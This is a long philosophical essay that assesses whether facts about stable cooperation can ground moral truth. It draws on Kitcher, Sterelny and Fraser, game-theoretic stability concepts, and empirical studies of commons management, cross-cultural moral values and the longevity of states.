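*Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher 2012) gives morality much the same function but doesn't begin with moral facts. Our ancestors, like chimpanzees, cared enough about one another to live in groups but not enough to do it smoothly. When one animal ignored what another plainly wanted, which Kitcher calls an "altruism failure", a conflict followed and the group spent hours making peace. Early humans began to deal with this by agreeing on rules, probably about sharing food and not starting fights. Kitcher therefore sees ethics as a *social technology* that improves by solving problems, just as cars and aeroplanes improved transport even though there is no perfect transport system for engineers to discover.

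Kitcher then defines truth in terms of progress. A moral statement is true if people would adopt the corresponding rule in some progressive change and keep it through all later ones. "It is right to tell the truth" is a good candidate. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, argues that people will need honest information from one another for as long as they live together, so no later improvement is likely to remove the rule.

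Kitcher puts progress first because of what he finds in the history of moral reform. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, wrote a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman because his employer asked him to, and then felt uneasy about it. He became a lifelong opponent of slavery only after long reflection and many arguments with other people. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, he saw a screen glow, and we can explain how the rays made it glow. Kitcher sees no comparable explanation of how Woolman detected the wrongness of slavery when the thousands of people around him who did similar things did not.

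Sterelny and Fraser have an answer, since their moral facts are ordinary social facts and people can respond to them without understanding how. Linnaeus and his successors classified plants and animals reliably before anyone had an evolutionary theory to explain why their methods worked. Woolman's unease could likewise have been a reliable response that he could not justify. It is harder to explain why his neighbours, who had the same human emotions, did not feel it. Self-interest and local custom may be to blame, and Sterelny and Fraser list both as sources of error, but it is easy to say which causes led to error once we know which side was right.

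The two theories also differ over when a moral question has a true answer. On Kitcher's account, ethics acquired new functions as societies grew, and these functions can conflict. The earliest rules kept the members of a band roughly equal, whereas later ones encouraged people to develop their talents, which made them less equal. Kitcher thinks that no expert can settle such conflicts and that some moral questions may have no true answer. Sterelny and Fraser face a version of the same problem. They acknowledge that a package with larger total gains may distribute them less evenly, but their definition doesn't determine how to weigh the size of the gains against how evenly they are distributed.

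Allen Buchanan, a moral and political philosopher, suspected that Kitcher's account left unclear whether the function of ethics is to remedy altruism failures or only to prevent the trouble they cause. If it is only to prevent trouble, a society could apparently succeed even if it ignored people too weak to cause any. Kitcher replies that our ancestors had to treat the failures themselves, as a doctor treats an infection and not just the pain, and that in a small band this meant attending to everyone, because the members all needed one another. That may be right about a small band, but it doesn't apply to Railton's king, who could safely tax a thousand scattered shepherds.

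Sterelny (2012), in *Morality's Dark Past*, had already pressed Kitcher on this point by asking who benefits from the technology. He argued that most of what is good in human social life comes from sympathy and trust, and that explicit norms have served mainly as tools of exploitation since farming began. Rulers in early states paid for expensive religions that declared their power was the will of heaven. Sterelny concluded that this history debunks morality.

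This can be combined with what he later wrote with Fraser, although it sounds like the opposite. The norms of ancient Egypt may have been terrible *because* other norms would have supported much fairer and more productive cooperation, and according to the later theory, that is an objective fact. The dark history is a bigger problem for the claim about learning, because if elites shaped most of the norms people have lived under for the last ten thousand years, facts about cooperation have had only a limited influence on what people believe.

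### Are these moral facts at all?

The philosopher of biology John Wilkins read a draft of Sterelny and Fraser's paper and agreed with most of it, but objected to the word "moral". In *Morality and evolution 2* (Evolving Thoughts, 2014), he imagines one society that admires looking out for oneself and another that values cooperation. The cooperative society will build better infrastructure, science and trade, and its members will on average do better. Wilkins calls these facts about survival, not moral facts. He argues that survival isn't good by definition, and that it may be better to die with dignity than to live without it. Facts about cooperation can explain why we have moral rules, but he thinks explaining the rules doesn't justify them.

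This objection to making survival the standard doesn't apply to Sterelny and Fraser, who care about how well cooperation serves people's interests and how people share the gains. But we can easily repair it by asking why facts about *cooperation* should count as moral facts, any more than facts about survival do.

The best reply is that we identify moral facts by what morality does. Isserow describes this as a common method among naturalists, who work out what role morality plays in human life, such as making stable cooperation possible, and then look for the natural facts that fit it. A sailor may believe he is steering by a lamp that a god hung in the sky, but he is steering by a star, because the star guides him. Similarly, if facts about cooperation shape our better moral beliefs and explain why acting on them works, then those beliefs are about cooperation, whatever the believers would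 say, and the facts need nothing further to make them moral.

This reply works only if the role includes everything essential to morality. Many people think that a moral requirement gives everyone a reason to obey, whatever they want, and facts about cooperation don't obviously give everyone such a reason. Sterelny and Fraser say that if this idea is central to the ordinary notion of a moral norm, then on one standard way of matching everyday concepts to science there are no moral facts, though there may be facts that come close. Their disagreement with Wilkins would then be largely about what to call those facts.

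The dignity example is harder to treat as a disagreement about labels. Suppose the most productive and stable package of norms for some group required a few members to accept daily humiliation, and they did. Wilkins can say that the arrangement works but is wrong. Sterelny and Fraser would have to accept that the norm is right, unless they could show that some less degrading package works about as well and that no near-optimal package includes the humiliation.

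## What does "stable across environments" mean, and does it pick out one set of norms?

Sterelny and Fraser require the gains from cooperation to be stable, but game theorists have several exact definitions of stability, and a norm can meet one and fail another.

### Four kinds of stability

In an *equilibrium*, such as foot-binding in China, nobody gains by changing alone. The definition doesn't cover what would happen if several people changed together.

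An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is a way of behaving that resists any rare alternative once nearly everyone has adopted it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to someone who plays A against someone who plays B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, one of these conditions holds:

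- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so S does better than T against S.
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so the two do equally well against S, but S does better against T.

While T is rare, almost everybody's partner plays S, so payoffs against S matter most. The occasional meetings with T matter only if the payoffs against S are tied.

Both definitions assume a single small disturbance, but real people keep making mistakes and trying new things. A pattern is *stochastically stable* if a society whose members keep making mistakes still spends a substantial share of its time in that pattern over the long run, however rare the mistakes become. Yildiz points out in *Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that even an equilibrium that each person would lose by leaving can fail this test.

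Finally, a pattern is *resilient* if it can recover from a large shock to the society, such as a war or a sudden wave of newcomers.

In all four cases we hold the environment fixed and disturb people's behaviour. To test whether a norm is stable *across environments*, we also have to vary the payoffs, the size of the group or the chance of meeting again, and see whether the norm still passes.

### Cheating is stable everywhere

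In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other person does, so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect.

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another. One possible norm is permanent retaliation: cooperate until your partner defects, then defect for ever. Someone who always cooperates with a retaliator can expect

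3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Someone who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that cooperating yields at least as much when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d. So permanent retaliation is an equilibrium when d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The table gives the expected totals for three environments.

| Chance of another round | Cooperator meets retaliator | Defector meets retaliator | Defector meets defector | Retaliator meets defector |
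|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

Permanent retaliation is an equilibrium at 0.9 and 0.6 but not at 0.4. Constant defection is an equilibrium at all three, because anyone who tries cooperating with a constant defector loses a point. If the right norm were the one stable in the widest range of environments, constant defection would be the right norm.

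So a defender of the stability view also has to count the gains, as Sterelny and Fraser do. At 0.9 and 0.6, two retaliators each get three times as much as two defectors. But stability then becomes a test that norms have to pass, and the size and distribution of the gains determine which of those that pass is best.

The other definitions show more about the cooperative norm, but stability still fails as the sole standard under them. At 0.9, retaliators resist a rare defector, who gets 14 while they get 30. But unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as retaliators when there are no defectors, so retaliation meets neither condition for evolutionary stability, and unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance. A defector who meets one of them gets 5 every round, or 50 in total. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, a rare defector does better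 than anyone else, so defection can spread through a cooperative society.

Resilience depends heavily on the environment. Suppose that after a shock, a share *p* of the population are retaliators, the rest always defect, and everyone meets at random. If the chance that a pair meets again is 0.9, retaliators average 30p + 9(1 − p) and defectors average 14p + 10(1 − p), so retaliators do better as long as they are more than 1 in 17 of the population. If the chance is 0.6, they need to be more than half. The same norm could therefore recover from near-extinction in a village where people meet constantly, but collapse after a much milder shock in a town where they meet less often.

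Under permanent retaliation, a single accidental offence also ends cooperation between two people for good. A milder norm would have both of them defect for a fixed number of rounds after any offence, then cooperate again. An offender gains 2 points from the offence and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so punishment deters if the chances of reaching those rounds add up to at least 1. If the chance of each further round is 0.9, two rounds of punishment are enough, since 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If it is 0.6, three are needed. Both norms are equilibria, but only the milder one allows people to recover from mistakes. Requiring resilience therefore favours forgiveness in this case, which is encouraging for the stability view.

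### Why mistakes can favour the worse norm

The stag hunt is a simpler game in which nobody is tempted to cheat. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 each. A lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria. Both strategies are also evolutionarily stable, because a hare hunter among stag hunters gets 3 instead of 4, and a stag hunter among hare hunters gets 0 instead of 3. If a share *p* of people hunt stag, a stag hunter averages 4*p*, so hunting stag is better than hunting hare only when more than three-quarters of the others hunt stag.

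In a hypothetical band of eight hunters, each hunter chooses stag or hare every season. Each picks whichever would have been better given what the other seven did last season, but has a one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Stag is the better choice only if at least six of the other seven hunt it. If everyone has been hunting stag, two mistakes in the same season are enough to make the other six switch, and the band soon settles on hare. Two or more mistakes occur in about one season in five. The band can return to stag only if at least six hunters make a mistake in the same season, which happens less than once in 40,000 seasons.

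*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies this process in a finite population whose members shift toward whichever choice is currently more successful but also change their choices at random. It shows that continual random change drastically reduces the number of equilibria that survive in the long run. In games like the stag hunt, the survivor is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, in which everyone makes the choice that pays better on average if the other person is equally likely to choose either option. Here that choice is hare, which pays 3, while stag pays an average of 2. Peyton Young reached a similar result in the same journal issue for players who each know only part of what others did in the past.

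So we can't count on time to remove bad norms. The hare hunters would all be better off hunting stag, but their norm survives because hunting hare is safer for each of them when others are unreliable.

Mistakes can also favour the better equilibrium. If people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can only be retaliators or constant defectors, retaliation is risk-dominant whenever the chance of another round is above 0.6. When that chance is 0.9, retaliation does better than defection even when very few people retaliate, so mistakes lead a society into cooperation much more easily than out of it.

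Which convention a group settles on also depends on how people learn. Ille's *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation* models players on a grid who interact only with neighbours and copy whichever neighbour did best in the last round. If each player interacts with and observes the same few people, the group will probably settle on the more productive convention even though it is riskier. A small cluster of stag hunters can prosper in this model because its members mostly meet one another.

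People can also talk and agree to change their behaviour together. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton 2008) allows groups to do this when every member would gain, and gives these changes more weight than one person's unprofitable mistake. In two-player games, efficiency then takes priority over risk. Two hare hunters who agree to meet at dawn to hunt stag can each raise their payoff from 3 to 4 without waiting for anyone to make a mistake.

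So whether the stag norm is stable in the long run depends on how people learn and whether they can make agreements. A defender of the stability view can accept this, since how people learn is a natural fact. But he can't say that long-run survival favours good norms in general, because it does so only under conditions that many societies lack.

### Almost any norm can be stable

If people are patient enough, they can sustain a wide variety of arrangements. Economists call results of this kind *folk theorems*, because game theorists knew the basic idea long before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin 2008) gives a strong version. It covers any outcome that is possible in a single round and gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against hostile opponents. If the players are patient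 enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields that outcome, and the players would have reason to carry out the threats that support it. With three or more players, the theorem also requires, roughly, that players' payoffs can vary independently.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, anyone can secure 1 point a round by always defecting. Suppose Ann and Bob have a custom under which Bob always cooperates and Ann defects every other round. Ann averages 4 points a round and Bob averages 1.5. If either departs from the custom, both defect from then on. When the chance of another round is 0.9, neither gains by departing, so this lopsided custom is an equilibrium. Together they average 5.5 points a round, compared with 6 under full cooperation. A standard that counted only stability and total gains would rank the custom slightly below equal cooperation and far above mutual defection.

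But the lopsided custom is more fragile than the equal one. In rounds when both are supposed to cooperate, Bob could take 5 points by defecting, and he has less to lose than Ann because his future under the custom is so poor. The custom therefore holds only if the chance of another round is at least about 0.84, whereas equal cooperation needs only 0.5. In this example, requiring a norm to work in a wider range of environments favours fairness, but it wouldn't always. If Bob feared something worse than mutual defection, such as eviction, he would accept worse terms. Bargaining models in economics show how inequality can persist in such cases.

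The folk theorem describes what small numbers of patient players *could* sustain. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked what punishment could sustain in larger groups. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain the basic difficulty. Punishing a defector leaves the punisher worse off while everyone else shares the benefit, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others will do better than those who punish.

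*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two of Boyd and Richerson's models. In one, punishment makes free-riders cooperate, and a punisher can profit from the extra work the free-riders then do. Punishers, cooperators who never punish, and free-riders then coexist. In the other, punishers also punish people who fail to punish. This solves the problem of shirking, but it also means that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not the behaviour helps anyone.

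Suppose every household in a village must burn part of its grain each autumn. A household loses 2 points by burning its grain, 1 by punishing an offender, and 5 by being an offender. Anyone who refuses to burn grain or to help punish an offender is also an offender. If everybody else follows these rules, each household does better by burning its grain and joining in the punishments, even though the custom does no good at all. Once the custom is well established, offences are rare, so keeping it going takes little beyond the grain itself.

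Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (*Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, 2011) write that punishment, reputation and similar mechanisms can stabilise behaviours "ranging from ruthless spite to prosocial cooperation". Gintis (*The Puzzle of Prosociality*, 2001) shows that norms can be stable even if they reduce payoffs for both individuals and the whole group.

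Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish those who fail to punish. They simulated groups of 5 to 25 agents without assuming this. Agents could punish some free-riders and let others go, and someone who had been punished would later cooperate when the punisher was present. Cooperation evolved easily. This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't need punishment of non-punishers, but it is little help in judging whether punishment can also support harmful customs, because agents could not punish cooperators. In these simulations, the village could not have punished a household for keeping its grain if the household otherwise did its share of useful work.

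If many norms are stable, something else has to explain why people end up with good ones. Boyd and colleagues appeal to competition between groups, which can work only if the groups stay different for long enough. They simulated 500 groups of 100 people with two customs, each more beneficial to follow wherever it was common. People copied those who did well, looking outside their own group 2% of the time. When success had a weak influence on copying, only about a fifth of the variation was between groups, but when it had a strong influence, about four-fifths was. So groups can keep different customs for a long time despite contact with each other, which leaves differences for competition to select among.

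This explanation relies heavily on competition, which favours whatever helps groups compete, whether that is irrigation and honest trade or skill at raiding. Success in competition can't distinguish between these, so the stability view needs another standard that can.

### Do several best packages mean relativism?

Even if we count the gains, more than one package of norms may be best. Sterelny and Fraser think there is probably "no single set of optimal norms", partly because groups live in different circumstances. As with polygamy, a single standard can support different norms in different circumstances, so this variation alone doesn't amount to relativism.

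Ties within a single society are harder. Two inheritance rules might work equally well for the same farmers. One divides the land among all the children, and the other gives it to whichever child stays to look after the parents. Each rule belongs to a near-optimal package. If that is enough to make a maxim true, then "the land should go to all the children" and "the land should go to the child who stays" are both true of the same farm.

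A defender could avoid the contradiction by counting a maxim as true only if it belongs to *every* near-optimal package. Some ban on violence within the group and some rule about keeping agreements would surely qualify. But most details of people's actual morality would not, and neither inheritance rule would be morally required.

It seems better to say that the right rule depends on which near-optimal package the group already follows. For example, driving on the right is wrong in Britain because everybody else there drives on the left, and it would still be wrong even if the whole country thought the right-hand side was nobler. Existing practice is one of the circumstances that determine the correct rule, and nobody's moral opinion makes it correct. A drawback of this answer is that a group's history can settle what is right for its members, though only where the alternatives are about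 equally good.

David Wong's pluralism poses a deeper problem, because he thinks more than one *standard* may be acceptable. On his view, morality serves to make cooperation possible and to help people lead worthwhile lives. Because people are partly selfish, any adequate morality needs some norm of reciprocity, so that those who help others don't always lose by it. Wong also excludes moralities that can be justified to their followers only with falsehoods. But he thinks these limits allow moralities that rank important values differently, and that nothing further makes one ranking correct.

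Suppose a woman is offered work overseas and her parents would like her to stay. In one society, people put family ties first and expect her to decline. In another, they put personal independence first and would blame her parents for pressing her. Both societies might keep the peace, look after the old and raise children successfully. Their members could agree on all the effects of staying or leaving but disagree about how much those effects matter, and Wong thinks both may be right by the standards of an adequate morality.

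The stability view has the same difficulty weighing the size of the gains against their distribution. Imagine five people choosing between a package that gives them 10 points each and another that gives three of them 20 each and the other two 9 each. Each would get 5 without cooperation, so everyone has a reason to stay under either package. The unequal package produces 78 points in total and the equal one 50. We still can't tell from these numbers which package is better, because that depends on how much equality is worth.

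Railton would choose the unequal package for its greater total, if these points measure people's interests. Both packages pass Sterelny and Fraser's test if it requires only that everyone has a reason to stay. Sterelny and Fraser could accept a range of permissible answers, a limited relativism that would bring them close to Wong. Mutual cheating and burning grain for no reason would still be wrong under every acceptable standard, but some of the disagreements people care about most would have no single correct answer.

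### Whose stability, for how long, where and at what price?

In the original story behind the prisoner's dilemma, police question two criminals separately, and "cooperating" means staying silent. A norm of permanent retaliation against informers would serve the criminals very well at the expense of their future victims, so it matters whose cooperation counts. Even honest groups can conflict in this way. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (Schnell and Muthukrishna, 2024) models people who belong to both a small group and a larger one, and care about their reputation in each. Under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in the small group undermines cooperation in the large one. For example, a family may admire an official for giving every job to a cousin, even though this ruins the civil service. Railton's standard includes everyone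 affected, but a theory about what is best "for a group" needs some way of choosing the group.

Whether a norm counts as stable also depends on the period considered. With a hundred stag hunters instead of eight, it takes about 25 mistakes in one season to tip everyone into hunting hare. If each hunter makes a mistake one time in ten, this happens less than once in 50,000 seasons. The stag norm fails the long-run test, but it could easily outlast every society that has ever existed. By contrast, a norm that lets everyone cut timber freely may keep a town rich and peaceful for forty years but leave it with no forest. A period of a few generations seems more relevant to human life than a single season or eternity, though we can't derive its exact length from the mathematics.

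The choice of environments can decide the outcome by itself. If a norm has to be an equilibrium even when the chance of another round is 0.4, constant defection qualifies but permanent retaliation does not. A defender might propose a conditional norm, such as "cooperate with people you are likely to meet again". This works across all three environments, but only because it prescribes behaviour separately for each. We can turn any collection of local rules into one universal norm by adding enough conditions, so requiring stability across environments then excludes very little. The conditional norm also permits travellers to cheat people they will never see again.

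The defender can reply that we should judge norms together with their institutions. At 0.4, defecting against a retaliator gains only 0.67 points, so if a court fined the first person to break an agreement 1 point, people would do better by cooperating. Strangers could then trade safely. Whether the norm against cheating strangers is right would depend partly on whether such a court is possible, what it would cost to run, and whether the same power to fine people could be used to make them burn grain.

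Even when everyone can see which norm is more productive, that norm may be too risky for some people. Stag hunters give up a guaranteed 3 points for a chance of 4, and if only half of them turn up, they average 2. This may be a good risk for people with stored food, but the hare norm may be better for people who would starve after one bad season, even though it yields less. Someone has to decide how much productivity to give up for safety, and whether that trade is acceptable when some people bear more of the risk than others. Facts about stability show what people would lose under each choice, but a defender of the view needs a further standard to say which losses are acceptable.

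## What does research on real institutions show?

Game theorists can work out which norms would hold under given payoffs, but in real communities the payoffs aren't specified in advance. If the stability view is right, people must be able to discover by observation which norms keep cooperation going. Some researchers have compared communities that look after their forests and canals with communities that ruin them. Others have studied what different societies praise, or why some peoples and states outlast others. Such work can show that people nearly everywhere praise cooperation, or that certain rules last, but it is much harder to show that the rules that last are right.

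### Sharing water, forests and fish

When many people use the same forest, fishery or canal, each gains by taking more, but together they can ruin it. Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that the users could not prevent this themselves and recommended state control or private ownership. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies of communities that had prevented it. They found no specific rules that all the long-lived communities shared, but they did find more general similarities, which Ostrom set out in 1990 as eight design principles.

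Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded which principles each community met and whether it had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in total. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many communities succeeded with and without each principle.

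| Principle | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
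| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small organisations nested in larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Two forests in the hills of Nepal show why it might matter whom the monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, every household helped pay for two guards, and the users supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the users had no control over them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much timber from the Dhulikhel forest. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, and few people complied.

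A list of features found in long-lived communities can mislead because failed communities may have had the same features, a problem known as survivorship bias. For example, 27 of the 31 successful communities with a clear record on this point had nested organisation, but so did 13 of the 20 failures. Cox and colleagues could make this comparison because they included failures, though no study can include communities that collapsed before anyone wrote about them.

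The figures also don't establish that the principles cause success. Among 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Bias can also make the principles look more effective than they are. Neighbours who trust one another may find it easier both to agree on boundaries and to leave the trees alone, and some critics think this trust explains most of the success. Researchers who were looking for Ostrom's principles don't seem to have been biased towards finding them, since the 60 of 91 studies that evaluated the principles by name were, if anything, slightly less favourable than the rest.

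Even with these doubts, this is probably the best evidence that the facts the stability view needs exist and that people can find them. Researchers have identified kinds of rule that help small communities sustain a shared resource. It is less clear whether the finding extends to larger or less isolated communities. Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems, and they cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India in which those with closer links to towns and markets generally cooperated less. Rules that work in an isolated community may therefore fail the requirement that norms hold up across a range of conditions.

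Success here means that the forest or fishery lasted, not that the rules treated everyone well. Clear rules about who may use a resource often work by keeping people out. In one study of village fisheries, excluding outsiders was the main way of limiting the catch. We can't judge from the health of a fishery whether the villagers were right to turn away hungry outsiders.

### What sixty societies praise

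*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The researchers derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. Bravery and deference are included because a contest that ends with one side backing down harms both sides less than a fight. The theory predicts that no society will regard any of the seven as bad in itself.

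The study used reports on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' work, with the sample designed to represent every region of the world. Researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and two researchers judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant. In 961 of the resulting 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

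Respect for property turned up in 90% of the societies, help for family in 78%, help for the group in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, deference in 58%, bravery in 53% and fair division in 15%. For fair division, the coders counted only the division of something in dispute, not sharing in general, and at first they agreed with one another little more often than chance would predict. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that few societies care about fairness. The coders also found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about.

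The 961 is less striking than it looks. The coding rules counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which biases the result towards praise. The theory can also accommodate awkward cases, because it allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it interferes with another. Curry and colleagues explain the thieves of Chuuk this way, arguing that admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property. Because the seven values can override one another, only a very unusual society could refute the theory. Still, a society that despised people simply for helping their relatives would have refuted it, and they found none.

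The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, pointed out that the theory's defenders have to show both that people moralise cooperation and that they don't moralise other things, and people everywhere have strong moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the examples of the ban on killing cows in India and bans on selling kidneys, the latter of which prevent exchanges that both sides want. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* likewise objects that the theory neglects disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues replied that people moralise disgust only where it helps with a problem of cooperation, such as getting rid of corpses that could spread disease, and that Hindus may see cows as family or as a mark of group identity. They present these guesses as matters for further research. Sterelny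 and Fraser don't need the guesses to be right, because they already accept that moral thinking serves several purposes.

So the study supports the claim that people widely praise cooperative behaviour. It gives little reason to think that whatever they praise is right, and some of its own examples count against that. Curry and colleagues note that societies differ in what people may own, and they include "each other" in their list. A rule against helping another man's slave to escape would presumably count as respecting property. In their reply to critics, they suggest that cooperation could explain why some societies have treated rape as a form of theft, and why some people think it honourable to punish those who defy their elders by eloping. These explanations may be correct, but they don't justify the practices.

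### Counting moral words in 256 societies

Coding paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals*. They compiled lists of words for each of the seven values, such as "gallant" for heroism and "birthright" for property, and counted how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They used the earlier hand coding to work out what word counts suggest a value is present. By this method, most of the values appear in most societies. The estimates range from 90% of societies for group loyalty to 47% for fairness, with only small differences between regions.

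The computer's judgements matched the hand coding about 80% of the time, but this is a poor result because most paragraphs contain nothing to find. Human coders found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The computer flagged 579, and 469 of those were false alarms. A program that never flagged a paragraph would have matched the human coders 94% of the time. These errors add up when counting whole societies. In the original 60, the computer found fairness in 58%, while hand coding found it in 15%.

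Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate. They argue that the computer probably errs to about the same degree in the new societies, so the true figures there should resemble those for the original 60. This is reasonable, but nobody can check it without coding the new societies by hand. More fundamentally, counting words can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". Unlike the smaller study, the larger one therefore supports only the weaker claim that anthropologists describing a society's ethics commonly use words connected with these seven values.

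Reading some of the paragraphs turned up exceptions. The Pashtun admire a young man's daring theft, and the !Kung San of southern Africa "attach no value to fighting" and take healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues think people in these cases hold competing values rather than rejecting any of them. This seems plausible for the theft but less so for the San, who, as described, have no ideal of aggressive bravery.

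Neither study tests whether people come to value the kinds of cooperation that are beneficial in their circumstances, which matters more to the stability view than whether the same seven values appear everywhere. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* comes closer by examining the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Where communities traded with one another and used money, their stories placed more emphasis on helping others, trust, guilt and shame, and moral rules that apply to everyone. Comparisons between neighbouring groups give tentative evidence that markets cause part of this difference. If so, moral values change with opportunities for cooperation, as we would expect if people track facts about cooperation. But people who live by trade would have a motive to praise honesty towards strangers whether or not such honesty is what makes a norm right.

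### The Nuer and the Dinka

Competition between groups is another of Sterelny and Fraser's routes to better norms. Faria and Campos rely on it far more heavily in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law* (2021). They argue that true moral rules are those that help a group survive and reproduce, and that people can identify them through cultural group selection.

Faria and Campos point out that culture changes much faster than genes, because genes pass only from parents to children while people can learn from anyone. But under group selection, where a norm spreads only because groups without it collapse, its speed depends on how often groups collapse. Suppose that 5% of groups have a useful norm, and that in each generation 10% of the groups without it collapse and groups with it take their place. Even if no group with the norm ever fails, the norm takes 28 generations, or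 about 700 years, to reach 95% of groups. That is faster than most genetic change, but trade, weapons and farming can all change in 700 years, so the norm may no longer be useful by the time it has spread. Copying a successful neighbour is faster, though the copiers may pick up the wrong habit.

The main example in Faria and Campos is the Nuer and the Dinka, two neighbouring peoples in what is now South Sudan. They were genetically similar and lived in the same environment but had quite different customs. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath concluded in 2009 that differences in marriage institutions allowed the Nuer to raise larger fighting forces and expand into Dinka land.

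This comparison is better than most because the two peoples were similar, and neither climate nor ancestry is likely to explain why one of them expanded. But it is only one pair, and the two differed in many customs, so it is hard to be sure how much of the expansion was due to marriage customs. Cases like this also attract more attention because one side won. Neighbours with different marriage customs who stayed where they were would be just as informative, but people have less reason to write about them.

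If the account is correct, an institution can spread because it helps its members defeat other people. On a theory that equates moral truth with a group's survival and reproduction, this seems to count in favour of Nuer marriage customs. Sterelny and Fraser can call the war a failure of cooperation only if they count the Nuer and the Dinka as one group, and the expansion doesn't support counting them that way.

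### Do old states have better norms?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death changes with age, to pre-modern states. They found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. According to the website Resilience, the researchers' own database covers 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and a second database of 291 societies gave similar results. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the archaeologist Kohler says droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on what is going on inside a society.

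A state that has lasted 150 years is more likely to fall in the next decade than it was at 50, so anyone who holds the stability view has reason not to trust a long record of survival.

The levelling off could mean that the oldest states had found something that worked, or it could come from a change in which states are left. Suppose half of a group of states have a 10% chance of collapsing in any decade and the other half have a 2% chance. The average risk starts at 6%. After a century, most of the fragile states have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 4.4%, even though no state has become safer. The loss of fragile states could also keep the average risk level while the risk to each state was still rising.

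A state's lifespan is a poor measure of its norms. Conquerors can replace a government without changing how people marry, lend or share water. The irrigation communities of northern New Mexico have taken their disputes to the courts of several national regimes, and some of their current agreements go back to court settlements from more than a century ago. A state can also keep its name while its norms change. According to a University of Exeter statement, some societies came through crises and lasted much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves". The age of such a society is not evidence for the norms it gave up.

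Scheffer adds in the same statement that perceived unfairness may still drive discontent and violence, which is close to what Railton would expect. The rising risk is compatible with that explanation, but equally compatible with growing debts, corruption or exhausted soil.

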